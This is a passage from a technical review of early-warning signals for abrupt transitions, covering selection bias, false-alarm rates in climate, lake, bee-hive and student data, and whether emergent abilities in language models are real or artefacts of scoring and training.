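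In their reply, they tested this in two systems. In the population model, they now selected every run in which the population fell to 250, instead of only the runs that collapsed. The other system was the simple equation above, with λ = 5 and σ = 3.5, which has only one resting point and so cannot collapse into another state. They selected runs of this system that reached −4, about 3.6 standard deviations from the resting point, and analysed the 1,500 measurements before that moment. In both systems, the taus for variance and autocorrelation were clearly skewed towards positive values.

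The record had 1,500 measurements but covered less than four recovery times, so the excursion took up a large part of it. Tau values from the unselected runs of the simple equation were also widely scattered, which the reply attributes to this short window.

Drake's suggestion is partly right, because a population of 300 is in more danger than one of 504. But under the birth and death rates above, a population that has fallen to 300 still has only about a 7% chance of dying out before it recovers to its usual size. Anyone who knows the model can calculate that figure from a single count of the population, and a trend in its variance adds no information. The excursion is also fast, so any warning and response must be equally fast, although what is fast for the system may still be slow by human standards.

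The pattern has misled people in other fields. Boettiger and Hastings cite 1985 work by the biologist Russell Lande, which showed how a species could stay much the same for ages and then change quickly through small random steps alone. From the fossil record, it would then seem that something had pulled the species towards its new form. Similarly, if random noise triggers grokking, as one account holds, a researcher who examined only the training runs that grokked could mistake a lucky series of steps for a gradual loss of stability.

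Chance excursions cause only occasional false alarms, but Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the warning signals even though they have no abrupt transition. Collecting more data from such a system would make the false alarm more convincing.

### Comparing two explanations of a record

Boettiger and Hastings also tried a test that was much less prone to the bias. Rather than looking for a rise in one statistic, it compares two explanations of the whole record. In the first, the system is stable and its recovery rate stays constant. In the second, its distance from the threshold, r, shrinks steadily:

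r at time t = r₀ − mt

Here r₀ is the distance at the start and m is the speed of approach. If m is zero, the second explanation reduces to the first.

For each explanation, a computer finds the settings that make the observed measurements most probable. That highest probability is the explanation's likelihood, calculated by multiplying together the probabilities of each measurement after the first, given the one before it. The test statistic is twice the difference between the logarithms of the two likelihoods, and a large value favours an approaching threshold.

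When the two ecologists applied this test to the chance collapses, it did not produce the false alarms that variance and autocorrelation had. This is likely because a steady approach to a threshold should change the fluctuations throughout the record, whereas a chance excursion changes only the end. They warn that the bias can still affect the method. In a very short record, the excursion may make up most of the data, and a steady loss of stability could then fit it quite well.

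### Detection rates and false-alarm rates

The second 2012 study, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measures how well this likelihood method and the usual indicators separate real approaches from stable systems. It uses three records:

- **A simulated population.** The same population model supplied 40 measurements, this time with the outside pressure rising steadily.
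- **Water fleas.** Drake and Blaine Griffen had pushed laboratory populations of *Daphnia* towards a crash. The study uses 16 measurements from one of them.
- **An ice core.** Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen whose level in Antarctic ice reflects past temperature, provided 121 points from before an abrupt climate shift.

Estimating an error rate takes many records, so the two ecologists simulated them. For each original record, they fitted two models, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a threshold, and used each to generate 500 new records. They then refitted both models to all 1,000 and calculated the test statistic for each. For comparison, they calculated Kendall's tau for variance and autocorrelation in simulated records of the same two kinds.

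They plotted the results as a receiver operating characteristic curve, a tool from signal processing. Each point represents one cut-off, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical. The curve runs from 0% on both axes, where the cut-off is so strict that nothing passes, to 100% on both, where everything passes. An indicator that works no better than chance follows the diagonal between these corners, because its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate at every cut-off. A good indicator's curve rises steeply at the left, because it detects most real approaches at cut-offs strict enough to keep false alarms rare.

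The two ecologists prefer the whole curve to a single test at the conventional 5% level. Using that level means treating a false alarm as the worse mistake, which makes little sense when the other mistake is failing to foresee a catastrophe.

Two points from each curve show how the methods compared:

| Record | Measurements | Detection by variance at 5% false alarms | Detection by likelihood at 5% false alarms | False alarms by variance at 90% detection | False alarms by likelihood at 90% detection |
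|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, rising variance was almost useless. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught about 5% of real approaches, so an alarm would have been no evidence that a threshold was near. The taus from stable systems were spread over the whole range instead of clustering around zero, as were those from systems approaching a threshold. One stable series reached a tau of 0.7 for autocorrelation by chance, which an analyst could easily have taken for a strong warning.

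Variance had its best result in the simulated population. If a threshold is near in 5% of cases and the false-alarm rate is 5%, an alarm from variance would raise the probability that a threshold is near from 5% to 21%, and an alarm from the likelihood method would raise it to 39%. Most alarms from either method would therefore be false, even in this population.

The likelihood method was usually better, but in the simulated population it produced slightly more false alarms than variance did when set to catch 90% of approaches. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that comparing likelihoods is the most powerful test between two fully specified explanations. That guarantee no longer holds when the analyst has to estimate the settings from the same short record. With only 500 artificial records of each kind, part of the difference may also be luck.

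The original records also show why a good fit is weak evidence by itself. The test statistic was 5.1 for the simulated population, 6.0 for the water fleas and 83.9 for the ice core. The Akaike information criterion, a common rule for choosing between models, requires only a value above 2 here, so it would have favoured an approaching threshold in all three cases. But it provides no error rates. Those came only from the artificial records, which showed that a test sensitive enough to catch 90% of approaches in the water flea case would also raise a false alarm in about one in three stable systems.

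### A best case

All these results come from favourable conditions, a "best-case scenario" in the study's words. The artificial records were generated by the fitted models themselves, so every approach to a threshold was exactly the kind the likelihood method is designed to detect. The records also met the assumptions behind rising variance, so that indicator's failure is stronger evidence against it. Real systems may approach a threshold unevenly, change in ways that neither model describes, or be noisier. Boettiger points to a 2012 study by Charles Perretti and Stephan Munch in which the indicators failed at noise levels common in ecological data.

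The perfect score on the ice core means that 121 points were enough to distinguish one fitted model from the other, with no errors in 500 artificial records of each kind. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. More importantly, the result does not show whether the real climate shift came from a loss of stability, because the test can strongly favor one model even if both are wrong.

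The study's data preparation is also a concern. To match an earlier analysis, it drew straight lines between the ice-core measurements to get points evenly spaced in time. Elsewhere it warns that this creates artificial autocorrelation. It then fitted both models to this series, which was smoother than the original, so the artificial records were smoother too.

The water flea example is also a small case of hindsight selection, because the study chose that population because its variance had risen before the crash. Even in this favorable example, variance did no better than chance once the comparison included stable systems.

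### How many real collapses happen by chance

The simulations show that selecting only systems that collapsed can create an apparent warning where none exists, and how large this bias is for a given model, noise level and sampling rate. They cannot be used to estimate how many historical collapses were chance transitions, because the share of chance transitions in a simulation depends on the settings the researcher chooses.

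That missing share matters a great deal. Suppose a signal appears before 80% of collapses in which a threshold really was approaching, and before 10% of stable records in general. Someone might use that 10% to judge a famous collapse. If selection raises the figure to 50% among chance collapses, the same signal means much less. These numbers are invented for illustration, but the calculation is the one used earlier for alarms:

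| Share of collapses with a real approach | Chance that a collapse with a signal had a real approach, using 10% | The same, using 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 94% |
| 50% | 89% | 62% |
| 10% | 47% | 15% |

The selection bias is harmless if nearly all collapses occur in systems that were really approaching a threshold. But if most collapses happen by chance, a signal found in hindsight is probably a by-product of the collapse.

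Experts disagree about that share even for much-studied events. During the last ice age, Greenland warmed abruptly many times, in episodes called Dansgaard–Oeschger events. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen argued in 2010 that these were chance transitions without warning signals, and Andrea Cimatoribus and colleagues replied in 2013 that signals were present. Boettiger (2013) asked in his notebook whether the events might still be chance transitions. His own simulations make that a reasonable question, since finding a signal before an event selected in hindsight doesn't rule out chance.

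Financial crashes raise a similar problem. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* attributes crashes to random processes, yet finds that variability rose before every known crash it examined. It also finds seven strong increases in variability that no crash followed, during less famous periods when markets were rising. A list of crashes alone would omit these false alarms and make rising variability look like a perfect warning.

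Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by finding separate evidence of the cause, such as a record showing that outside pressure was rising. Where real comparison cases are missing, Boettiger (2013), in *Tipping Points Comment In Nature*, suggests simulating them, though the result depends on how accurate the model is. He and Hastings point out that experiments with replicates avoid the bias entirely. In these experiments, researchers can decide which populations to push towards a threshold and which to leave alone before anyone knows which will collapse.

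## Tests on climate, lakes and living populations

Outside a simulation, researchers must judge from evidence whether a system was approaching a threshold, a point past which its behaviour changes abruptly. Many studies use only records of shifts that happened. Others also include records without a shift, and a few researchers have pushed a living system towards its threshold while leaving a similar one alone.

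### Abrupt climate shifts of the past

In 2008 Vasilis Dakos, Marten Scheffer and their colleagues examined eight ancient climate shifts, including the ends of several ice ages and the drying of North Africa. Using only data from before each shift, they found that autocorrelation rose in all eight cases. The study could not measure a false-alarm rate, because it included no records without a shift.

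The researchers were careful about forecasting. In a press release, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research warned that human influence was changing the climate too fast to leave records long enough for the method. Scheffer explained in *'Calm before storm' may foreshadow climatic tipping point* (2008) that slowing shows a system is heading for a critical point, but in practice it is hard to tell how close that point is.

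Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, objected that rising autocorrelation is not enough to show that a threshold is approaching. The variance equals σ²/(2λ), so a fall in the recovery rate λ should raise the variance too, as long as the strength of the shocks, σ, stays the same. In some of the 2008 cases, autocorrelation apparently rose but variance did not. If those were real approaches to a threshold, σ² must have fallen in proportion to λ, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

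Ditlevsen and Johnsen also tested both indicators on 17 of Greenland's Dansgaard–Oeschger warmings, using the detailed NGRIP ice core. They found no significant rise in variance and autocorrelation before any of the warmings, and the waiting times between them looked random. They concluded that these were chance transitions and that hopes of predicting them "might be wishful thinking".

Their conclusion goes further than the data allow. They acknowledge that a rise in autocorrelation is hard to detect, so they could have missed a real one.

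Hummel, Boers and Rypdal (2025), in *Inconclusive early warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events across Greenland ice cores*, show how much the number of warnings detected depends on the statistical test. They first repeated a 2018 analysis by Boers, limited to fluctuations faster than about a century, which found rising variance before 11 of the 17 warmings and rising autocorrelation before seven. To judge whether a rise could be due to chance, Boers had compared it with artificial versions of the indicator's own curve. Hummel and colleagues instead made artificial versions of the ice-core data and recalculated the indicator from each. This reduced the counts to four for variance and two for autocorrelation. After further changes to the method, the final counts were five and two.

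With a false-alarm rate of 5%, 17 independent records with no threshold ahead would produce two or more alarms about 21% of the time, but five or more only about 0.1% of the time. The autocorrelation result could easily be luck, while the variance result probably is not. But variance can also rise because the shocks grew stronger. Hummel and colleagues compared six data series from four drilling sites and found no warming that was preceded by a significant rise in the same indicator in all six.

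Studies disagree, for example, about whether slowing preceded the warming that ended the Younger Dryas, a cold period. Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012), in *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, found robust signs of slowing. Hummel and colleagues found no significant rise in variance or autocorrelation before the warming in their most detailed evenly spaced series.

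*Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events* (Lohmann, 2025) avoided some of these problems by measuring recovery directly. A large volcanic eruption temporarily cools the climate, and ice cores preserve traces of both the eruption and the cooling. Individual eruptions differ greatly, but averaging over many gives a disturbance of roughly constant size. Lohmann started with 780 eruptions, excluded 34 that occurred during the abrupt changes, and compared the average response early in each cold or mild period with the average response later in the period. Eight measurements from the NGRIP ice core, including oxygen isotopes, dust and sodium, recorded the response.

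The response to eruptions stayed the same as the abrupt warmings approached, so there was no sign of slowing. But before the abrupt coolings that ended the mild periods, some key measurements showed a larger response and a slower recovery. Lohmann also calculated the usual statistical signals from the same core. Almost all of the eight measurements showed these signals before both kinds of change, although only weakly before the warmings. Many measurements had the statistical signal without the slowing it is supposed to reveal, while in some the slowing occurred with no signal.

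This is a better test of slowing than any trend in variance, but it still uses only periods that ended in an abrupt change. Many studies have examined the same few events, and their conclusions "remain deeply divided", according to *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (2026).

### Plankton in nine lakes

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, added the missing negative cases, in which no threshold was passed. They took long plankton records from nine lakes and first decided which ones had passed a threshold. To qualify, a record had to show an abrupt change over time, a matching abrupt response to temperature and nutrients, two distinct levels of plankton, and signs that the change did not simply reverse when conditions eased.

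Only four cases met these criteria: the phytoplankton (plant-like plankton) of Lakes Kinneret and Washington, and the zooplankton (animal plankton) of Lakes Kasumigaura and Monona. The final dataset had 44 series from before a transition and 242 without one. The series covered 9 to 30 years, with a median of 17.

O'Brien and colleagues tried several ways of removing trends and seasonal patterns from the data and kept whichever best predicted the real transitions, so their results probably overstate how well the indicators work. Most indicators still did no better than a coin toss. The classic method, a sliding window on one series at a time, was right only 29% of the time with yearly data. The best approach combined several series and was right 71% of the time with yearly data and 59% with monthly data, but both uncertainty ranges included 50%.

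These averages hide very different kinds of mistake. The table shows two versions of EWSNet, a machine-learning model trained to recognise approaching transitions, and eigenMAF, the indicator with the best balance between detection and false alarms. The table's base rate is the share of transitions in this dataset, 44 out of 286, or about 15%.

| Method | Data | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is right |
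|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, unscaled | Monthly | 92% | 80% | 17% |
| EWSNet, unscaled | Yearly | 88% | 94% | 15% |
| EWSNet, scaled | Monthly | 12% | 23% | 9% |
| EWSNet, scaled | Yearly | 8% | 3% | 33% |
| eigenMAF | Monthly | 62% | 51% | 18% |
| eigenMAF | Yearly | 70% | 48% | 21% |

The unscaled model caught about nine in ten transitions, so it would look excellent in a study of famous collapses. But it also flagged nearly all the cases without a transition, so an alarm barely changed the probability of one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model may still have some merit if missing a transition is worse than intervening needlessly, but a lake manager in that position could do almost as well by always intervening.

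The 44 series come from only four transitions, so the effective sample is also smaller than 44. Some of the 242 negative series changed abruptly too, but in ways that did not meet the criteria. An alarm before such a change counts as false here, although it might have been useful to a manager.

In 2016 Sarah Burthe and colleagues checked rising variance and autocorrelation against long ecological series and also found that these signals did not consistently predict abrupt change.

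### Sea ice that melts without a threshold

Some false alarms have a physical cause and will appear every time. In *False alarms*, Wagner and Eisenman (2015) found one in an idealised climate model. They ran 1,000 simulations in which the planet warmed until the Arctic lost its summer ice. The ice shrank steadily and crossed no threshold, yet the autocorrelation of its September area rose markedly while its variance fell.

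The reason is that open water warms and cools more slowly than ice. In a simplified version of the model, the temperature takes about one year to recover from a disturbance where there is ice and about five years where there is open water. With one measurement a year, autocorrelation rises from exp(−1) = 0.37 to exp(−1/5) = 0.82 when open water replaces ice. The same weather also disturbs the water's temperature less, and the variance falls to a fifth. Recovery really does slow, but this is because the sun and air are heating water instead of ice. Rietkerk and colleagues describe this kind of case when they say that resilience can decline without a tipping point.

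Ditlevsen and Johnsen proposed requiring variance to rise as well, which would prevent this false alarm. But Wagner and Eisenman describe a case in which both indicators rise. A colder planet radiates away extra heat less effectively, so disturbances grow larger and last longer as it cools. The only threshold in that simplified model is at absolute zero, which the planet can never reach.

The indicators do work in the same climate model when there is a threshold. Both rose before ice abruptly spread over the whole planet. An analyst who understood the physics could tell these situations apart, but not from the indicators alone.

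### Ten honey bee hives

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, had a group of similar cases that survived, which the climate studies lacked. Their data came from a 2018 experiment with ten hives in northern Italy. Five had heavy infestations of the mite *Varroa destructor* and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. Bees keep the hive near 35°C in summer, so a colony losing control of its temperature may be in trouble.

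Proverbio and colleagues calculated each indicator using only the data available up to that point, as a beekeeper would have to. They scored each indicator by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
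| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With five hives in each group and each hive counted once, chance alone typically shifts such a score by about 0.19, so none of these results is clearly different from chance. The best result came from the falling average, which is not a measure of slowing down.

They then turned the falling average into an alarm that went off when the trend stayed above a cut-off for at least five days. On the daily data it went off in three of the five collapsing hives and in all five survivors. On the 20-minute data it went off in all ten. The detection rates were 60% and 100%, and the false-alarm rate was 100% both times. Five survivors is a very small sample, but if the true false-alarm rate were below 55%, five false alarms out of five would happen less than 5% of the time.

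On the 20-minute data, alarms occurred in both groups of hives on 20 September, 23 September and 23 October. The shared dates suggest that the season or the weather set off many of them. Proverbio and colleagues think that an imperfect alert a month early could still be useful to beekeepers. That is true if the alert picks out some hives, but an alarm in every hive is no more useful than scheduling treatment for all of them in September.

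Their simulations help explain the failure. In a standard model of a colony, the death rate of foraging bees rises slowly until the colony can no longer sustain itself, and the usual slowing occurs. With 10,000 days of simulated data, the increases in variance and autocorrelation became statistically significant after about 1,600 days. With one year of data, no lasting signal appeared at any sampling frequency, and a colony with a bad mite infestation can die within a year or two.

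Temperature was also a poor indicator of a colony's health. In several hives the number of bees fell for weeks while the temperature stayed steady, and in others the temperature fell while the colony stayed as strong or grew.

### Experiments with controls

The best evidence that the signals are real comes from experiments in which researchers chose which systems to push toward a threshold. In 2010 John Drake and Blaine Griffen reported one such experiment on many separate laboratory populations of the water flea *Daphnia magna*. Some received less and less food, while the others lived in constant conditions. Signs of slowing appeared in the populations with declining food several generations before the threshold, unlike in the others.

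Hindsight selection can't explain that difference, because Drake and Griffen decided in advance which populations would run short of food. A change that affected the whole laboratory can't explain it either, because it would have affected both groups.

This could be consistent with the later reanalysis by Boettiger and Hastings, in which rising variance did no better than chance for one of these populations, because an indicator can be higher on average in threatened populations and still be nearly useless for a single one. Suppose that approaching a threshold raises an indicator by half of its standard deviation across populations. An experiment with 50 populations in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting that difference. An alarm on one population, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, would catch only about 13% of real approaches.

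In 2011 Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported an experiment on an entire lake. As *Resilience and Resource Management* describes, they caused the transition themselves by altering the food web. Over three years they gradually added predatory fish to a lake dominated by smaller fish and monitored an unaltered neighbouring lake. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web finished changing.

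The second lake is a useful comparison because it had the same weather as the first. Without it, a stormy summer could have explained a rise in the variability of the algae. But one reference lake gives very little information about the false-alarm rate. Even if it produced no alarm, the rate could still be as high as 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate is below 5% would take 59 undisturbed lakes without a single alarm.

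Carpenter and colleagues also knew what they were doing to the lake and roughly which parts of the food web would respond, while someone monitoring an ordinary lake may know neither.

### A date for the collapse of an ocean current

The Atlantic overturning circulation is a much harder case, because there is only one and nobody knows whether it is approaching a threshold. Direct, continuous measurements across the Atlantic began only in 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) used sea temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a stand-in for the circulation's strength. Both variance and autocorrelation had risen, which met the condition that Peter Ditlevsen and Johnsen had set in 2010.

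They then estimated a date for the collapse, assuming that the circulation behaves like the simplest kind of system with a threshold and that outside conditions have moved steadily towards that threshold since the 1920s. They fitted this model to the temperatures and extended it forward, which gave a collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095.

That range assumes that the model is right. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues argued in 2024 that the other uncertainties are too large to date a collapse, even if a threshold is approaching. The simple model may not describe the real ocean, the past trend may not continue, and temperatures in one region may not reflect the whole circulation. The older temperature records also have many gaps, and the methods used to fill them can change the statistics that the warning depends on. When they varied the datasets and assumptions,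 their estimated dates ran from 2050 to 8065.

The objection to the predicted date is convincing. It applies less strongly to the weaker claim that the circulation has lost some stability, because that claim does not require extrapolating into the future. But gaps in the data and a poor proxy would undermine it too.

Greenland's past may offer the closest thing to a test of whether the Atlantic circulation would give a signal before a collapse. Hummel and colleagues note that a future weakening of the circulation would resemble the ice-age coolings more than the warmings. They cite a 2024 study by Takahito Mitsui and Niklas Boers that found robust signals before the coolings in three ice cores. Lohmann's volcanic test also found some slowing before the coolings. These findings make an early signal more plausible, but we can't learn from them how often such a signal appears when no collapse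 follows, because every one of the ice-age mild periods ended in a cooling.

No observation is likely to settle the matter soon, because even if the circulation is still running in 2090, that will be consistent with the published range. Governments have to decide long before then, and they should give the predicted date little weight.

### Students who stopped practising

When people haven't agreed what outcome an alarm predicts, they may be tempted to find one afterwards. In *Early warning signals appear long before dropping out*, Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues (2026) looked for slowing in 1.67 million attempts at maths problems by 9,401 students on a digital learning platform. They calculated six indicators for each student and counted a warning when one of them moved more than two standard deviations from its running average at least twice in a row. At least one indicator gave a warning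 for 88.2% of students.

The 88.2% that Saqr and colleagues present as strong evidence of critical slowing down is only a detection rate, because their dataset consisted of students who had dropped out. The rule would have no value as a warning if it also flagged 88% of students who kept going.

The timing of the warnings is weaker evidence of a build-up towards dropping out than the study suggests. Only 0.1% of them came in the first quarter of a student's record, but a warning that early was impossible for most students, because the method needed 50 problems before it could calculate anything and the average student solved only 178. The strongest signals typically faded about 71% of the way through the record. If students were slowing down as they approached a threshold, the signals should have kept growing until the end.

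Saqr and colleagues discuss possible false positives, which were students whose warnings all came in the first half of their record. They describe these students as not later dropping out, which is hard to reconcile with a dataset of dropouts. They compared average scores before and after the warning in 1,021 such cases and found a change of at least 25% in 77.8% of them. They concluded that most of these supposed false alarms had been warnings of a major change in performance.

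That conclusion depends on percentage change, which is an unsuitable measure here. Scores were relative to the average for each problem, so a typical student's average was close to zero and even a small change was a large percentage. A move from 0.02 to 0.04 would be a 100% improvement, even though single scores had a standard deviation of 0.30.

In a rough calculation, students solve 178 problems with no change in ability, and their scores vary as much as those in the study. Noise alone makes the average scores of about 60% of them change by at least 25% between the problems before and after problem 70.

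The study's significance tests are more informative. The change was significant in 29.2% of cases, well above the 5% expected from noise alone, so some of the changes were probably real. But students also move on to new topics and get better or worse for many reasons. The study does not compare these students with students who had no warning, split at a similar point in their records, which would be the fair comparison. Scores rose after the warning in 58.9% of cases, so a teacher who stepped in to prevent a dropout would more often have found a student about to improve.

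Reinterpreting a false alarm can be reasonable, because a warning of one problem may reveal another, as with the lakes that changed abruptly without meeting the strict criteria. But if any change can make an alarm correct, the same looser rule has to apply to the cases with no alarm, because otherwise reinterpretation can only lower the false-alarm rate.

### Real effects and useful alarms

In the two studies that measured both rates, high detection rates came with many false alarms:

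| Cases | With a transition | Without one | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient climate shifts | 8 | 0 | 100% | Not measurable |
| Greenland warmings, revised test | 17 | 0 | 29% for variance, 12% for autocorrelation | Not measurable |
| Lake plankton series, methods in the table above | 44 | 242 | 8–92% | 3–94% |
| Bee hives, falling temperature | 5 | 5 | 60–100% | 100% |
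| Students | 9,401 | 0 | 88% | Not measurable |

(The Greenland detection rates assume that all 17 warmings were real approaches to a threshold, which is the very point in dispute.)

The experiments and the field records seem to disagree most about lakes, but the two lake studies addressed different questions. The signals worked in Carpenter's experiment and mostly failed in the nine monitored lakes. Carpenter and colleagues pushed one lake slowly in a known direction, monitored the relevant parts of its food web closely, and compared it with a neighbouring lake. O'Brien and colleagues had only monthly or yearly averages from lakes under several pressures at once, and tried to classify them all with a single set of indicators.

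Controls alone do not make a signal useful. The bee study had them, and they revealed that its alarm failed. Compared with the water fleas, the hives changed quickly, autumn affected every colony at once, and the sensors measured temperature rather than the number of bees.

Living systems can therefore show critical slowing down when conditions worsen slowly and researchers measure the right variable, but none of these studies supports using it as a general alarm for unfamiliar systems. AI researchers can copy the water-flea design by training many small models with controls. The sequence of released models is more like the Atlantic case, with a single record, an unknown outcome and no control in which progress continued as before.

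## Sudden abilities in language models, studied after they appeared

In some well-known cases, larger language models turned out to have abilities that smaller ones lacked. The threshold in these cases is the model size, or the amount of computing power used in training, past which scores on a task rise abruptly. The evidence is a curve drawn through the scores of separately trained models.

### A list of abilities that jumped

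Wei, Tay and colleagues compiled an influential list of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if models scored close to chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond that scale. In simple arithmetic, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (another word for weights).

This list could include an ability only after some larger model had shown it, so it has the same weakness as a collection of only lakes that collapsed. Scores for every listed ability were near chance before they jumped, but scores on many tasks that never jumped might also have been near chance.

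The same paper also supplies the negative cases. Two of its co-authors sorted all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests, by how scores changed with scale. Their lists add up as follows:

| Pattern | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Rose smoothly with scale | 58 |
| Jumped in GPT-3 or in Google's LaMDA models | 25 |
| Jumped only in PaLM, a later Google family | 42 |
| Stayed near chance in every model | 45 |
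| Other, such as too noisy or worse with scale | 40 |

Before PaLM, no model had shown progress on 87 tasks, and performance then jumped on 42 of them (48%). Predicting a jump on all 87 would have caught all 42 jumps and given 45 false alarms. A useful warning sign has to distinguish the tasks that jumped from those that didn't. Wei and colleagues compared the tasks' subject labels and found no clear trend. Arithmetic and mathematics tasks jumped relatively rarely, although some of the earliest examples of emergence came from arithmetic.

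The co-authors sorted the tasks after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that "near chance" is partly a matter of judgement. The curves also have large gaps between model sizes. GPT-3 came in eight sizes and LaMDA in 13, but PaLM came in only three. DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which had four sizes, seemed to jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The largest model took about 66 times as much computing power to train as the next one down, so a steady rise in scores between the two would look the same as a sudden one.

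The scale at which an ability appears also varies between models. On 14 tasks, a mid-sized PaLM model beat chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, which were trained with more computing power, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Models produce text in small pieces called tokens. If a test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, and each is right with probability p, then

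exact-match score ≈ p^L

The formula assumes that errors at different tokens are independent. That isn't true, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that it gives curves of the right shape. For a ten-token answer:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

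The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the exact-match score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, a model that gets half its tokens right has about a 91% chance of scoring exactly zero and appearing to have no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that would need correcting, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match.

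They also found that over 92% of the claimed jumps in BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This is less striking if most tasks used those rules anyway. More convincingly, LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

Some jumps may also be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about ten model families, which gives roughly 88,000 combinations where a jump could turn up. (They put the total at around a million, which does not match their own figures.) They claim that some reported cases of emergence are products of the analysis, not that emergence never happens.

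A jump created by scoring can still matter in practice. A program with one wrong token may not run, so its usefulness to someone who cannot fix it rises abruptly when the last error is gone.

A smoother score would be a better warning if it improved before accuracy jumped and stayed flat on tasks where accuracy never jumps. Wei and colleagues had already found that cross-entropy loss, a measure that falls as a model gives the right text more probability, improved before the jump on six BIG-Bench tasks. But on the three multiple-choice tasks among them, the wrong answers also became more probable, and the probabilities of right and wrong answers diverged only at about the scale where accuracy rose. Neither they nor Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether a smoother score also improves on tasks where accuracy stays at chance, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

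### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

The formula for long answers can't explain a jump on a test where each answer is a single letter. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss (cross-entropy loss on general text) instead of size. On some tasks, performance rose sharply only once this loss fell below a certain level, whether or not the scoring measure was smooth. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in smooth measures and within single training runs.

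Chance differences between training runs may also explain sudden jumps in ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, those that learned the task and those that did not. When the task was adding long numbers, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size, while the most common result jumped.

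This makes it hard to say when a jump will happen, even for someone who knows the odds. Suppose the chance of success is 20%, 50% and 80% at three successive sizes, and a developer trains one model at each size. In 32% of such series, the ability appears at the second size and stays. In another 32%, it first appears at the third. In 20%, a larger model lacks the ability that a smaller one had. In the remaining 16%, either all three models have the ability or none do.

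Zhao and colleagues found similar groups in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, after resetting its last layers and retraining it 80 times. The two groups remained when the researchers used a smooth measure of loss. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about as well as guessing or better in every run. The experiment shows less about knowledge than it might seem to, because models in the low group scored near zero by failing to give a valid multiple-choice answer, and many in the other group did little better than guessing.

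### Training for the test

The format of a test can therefore hide what a model knows. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined this with 56 models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models practice questions from other multiple-choice tests, then measured how much computing power a model needed before it beat chance on MMLU. This table covers the models trained before November 2023, which had probably had less practice of this kind:

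| Practice questions | Training compute at which scores leave chance (10²¹ operations) | Share of variation in scores that a straight line explains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 | 91% |
| 64,000 | 0.56 | 95% |

With the most practice, the threshold moved to models with 23 times less compute, and progress above it looked much more like a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Using the Brier score, by contrast, did not remove the jump on MMLU. Progress was also smoother when the test compared the probabilities a model assigned to the full text of each answer instead of asking it to pick a letter.

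Training models on test-like questions can also make progress seem faster than it is. Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU than older models trained with the same computing power, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all the models the same training on such questions, both gaps shrank to about half a point, too small to distinguish from zero. An analyst who plotted the original scores could mistake a change in how models were trained for an approaching threshold.

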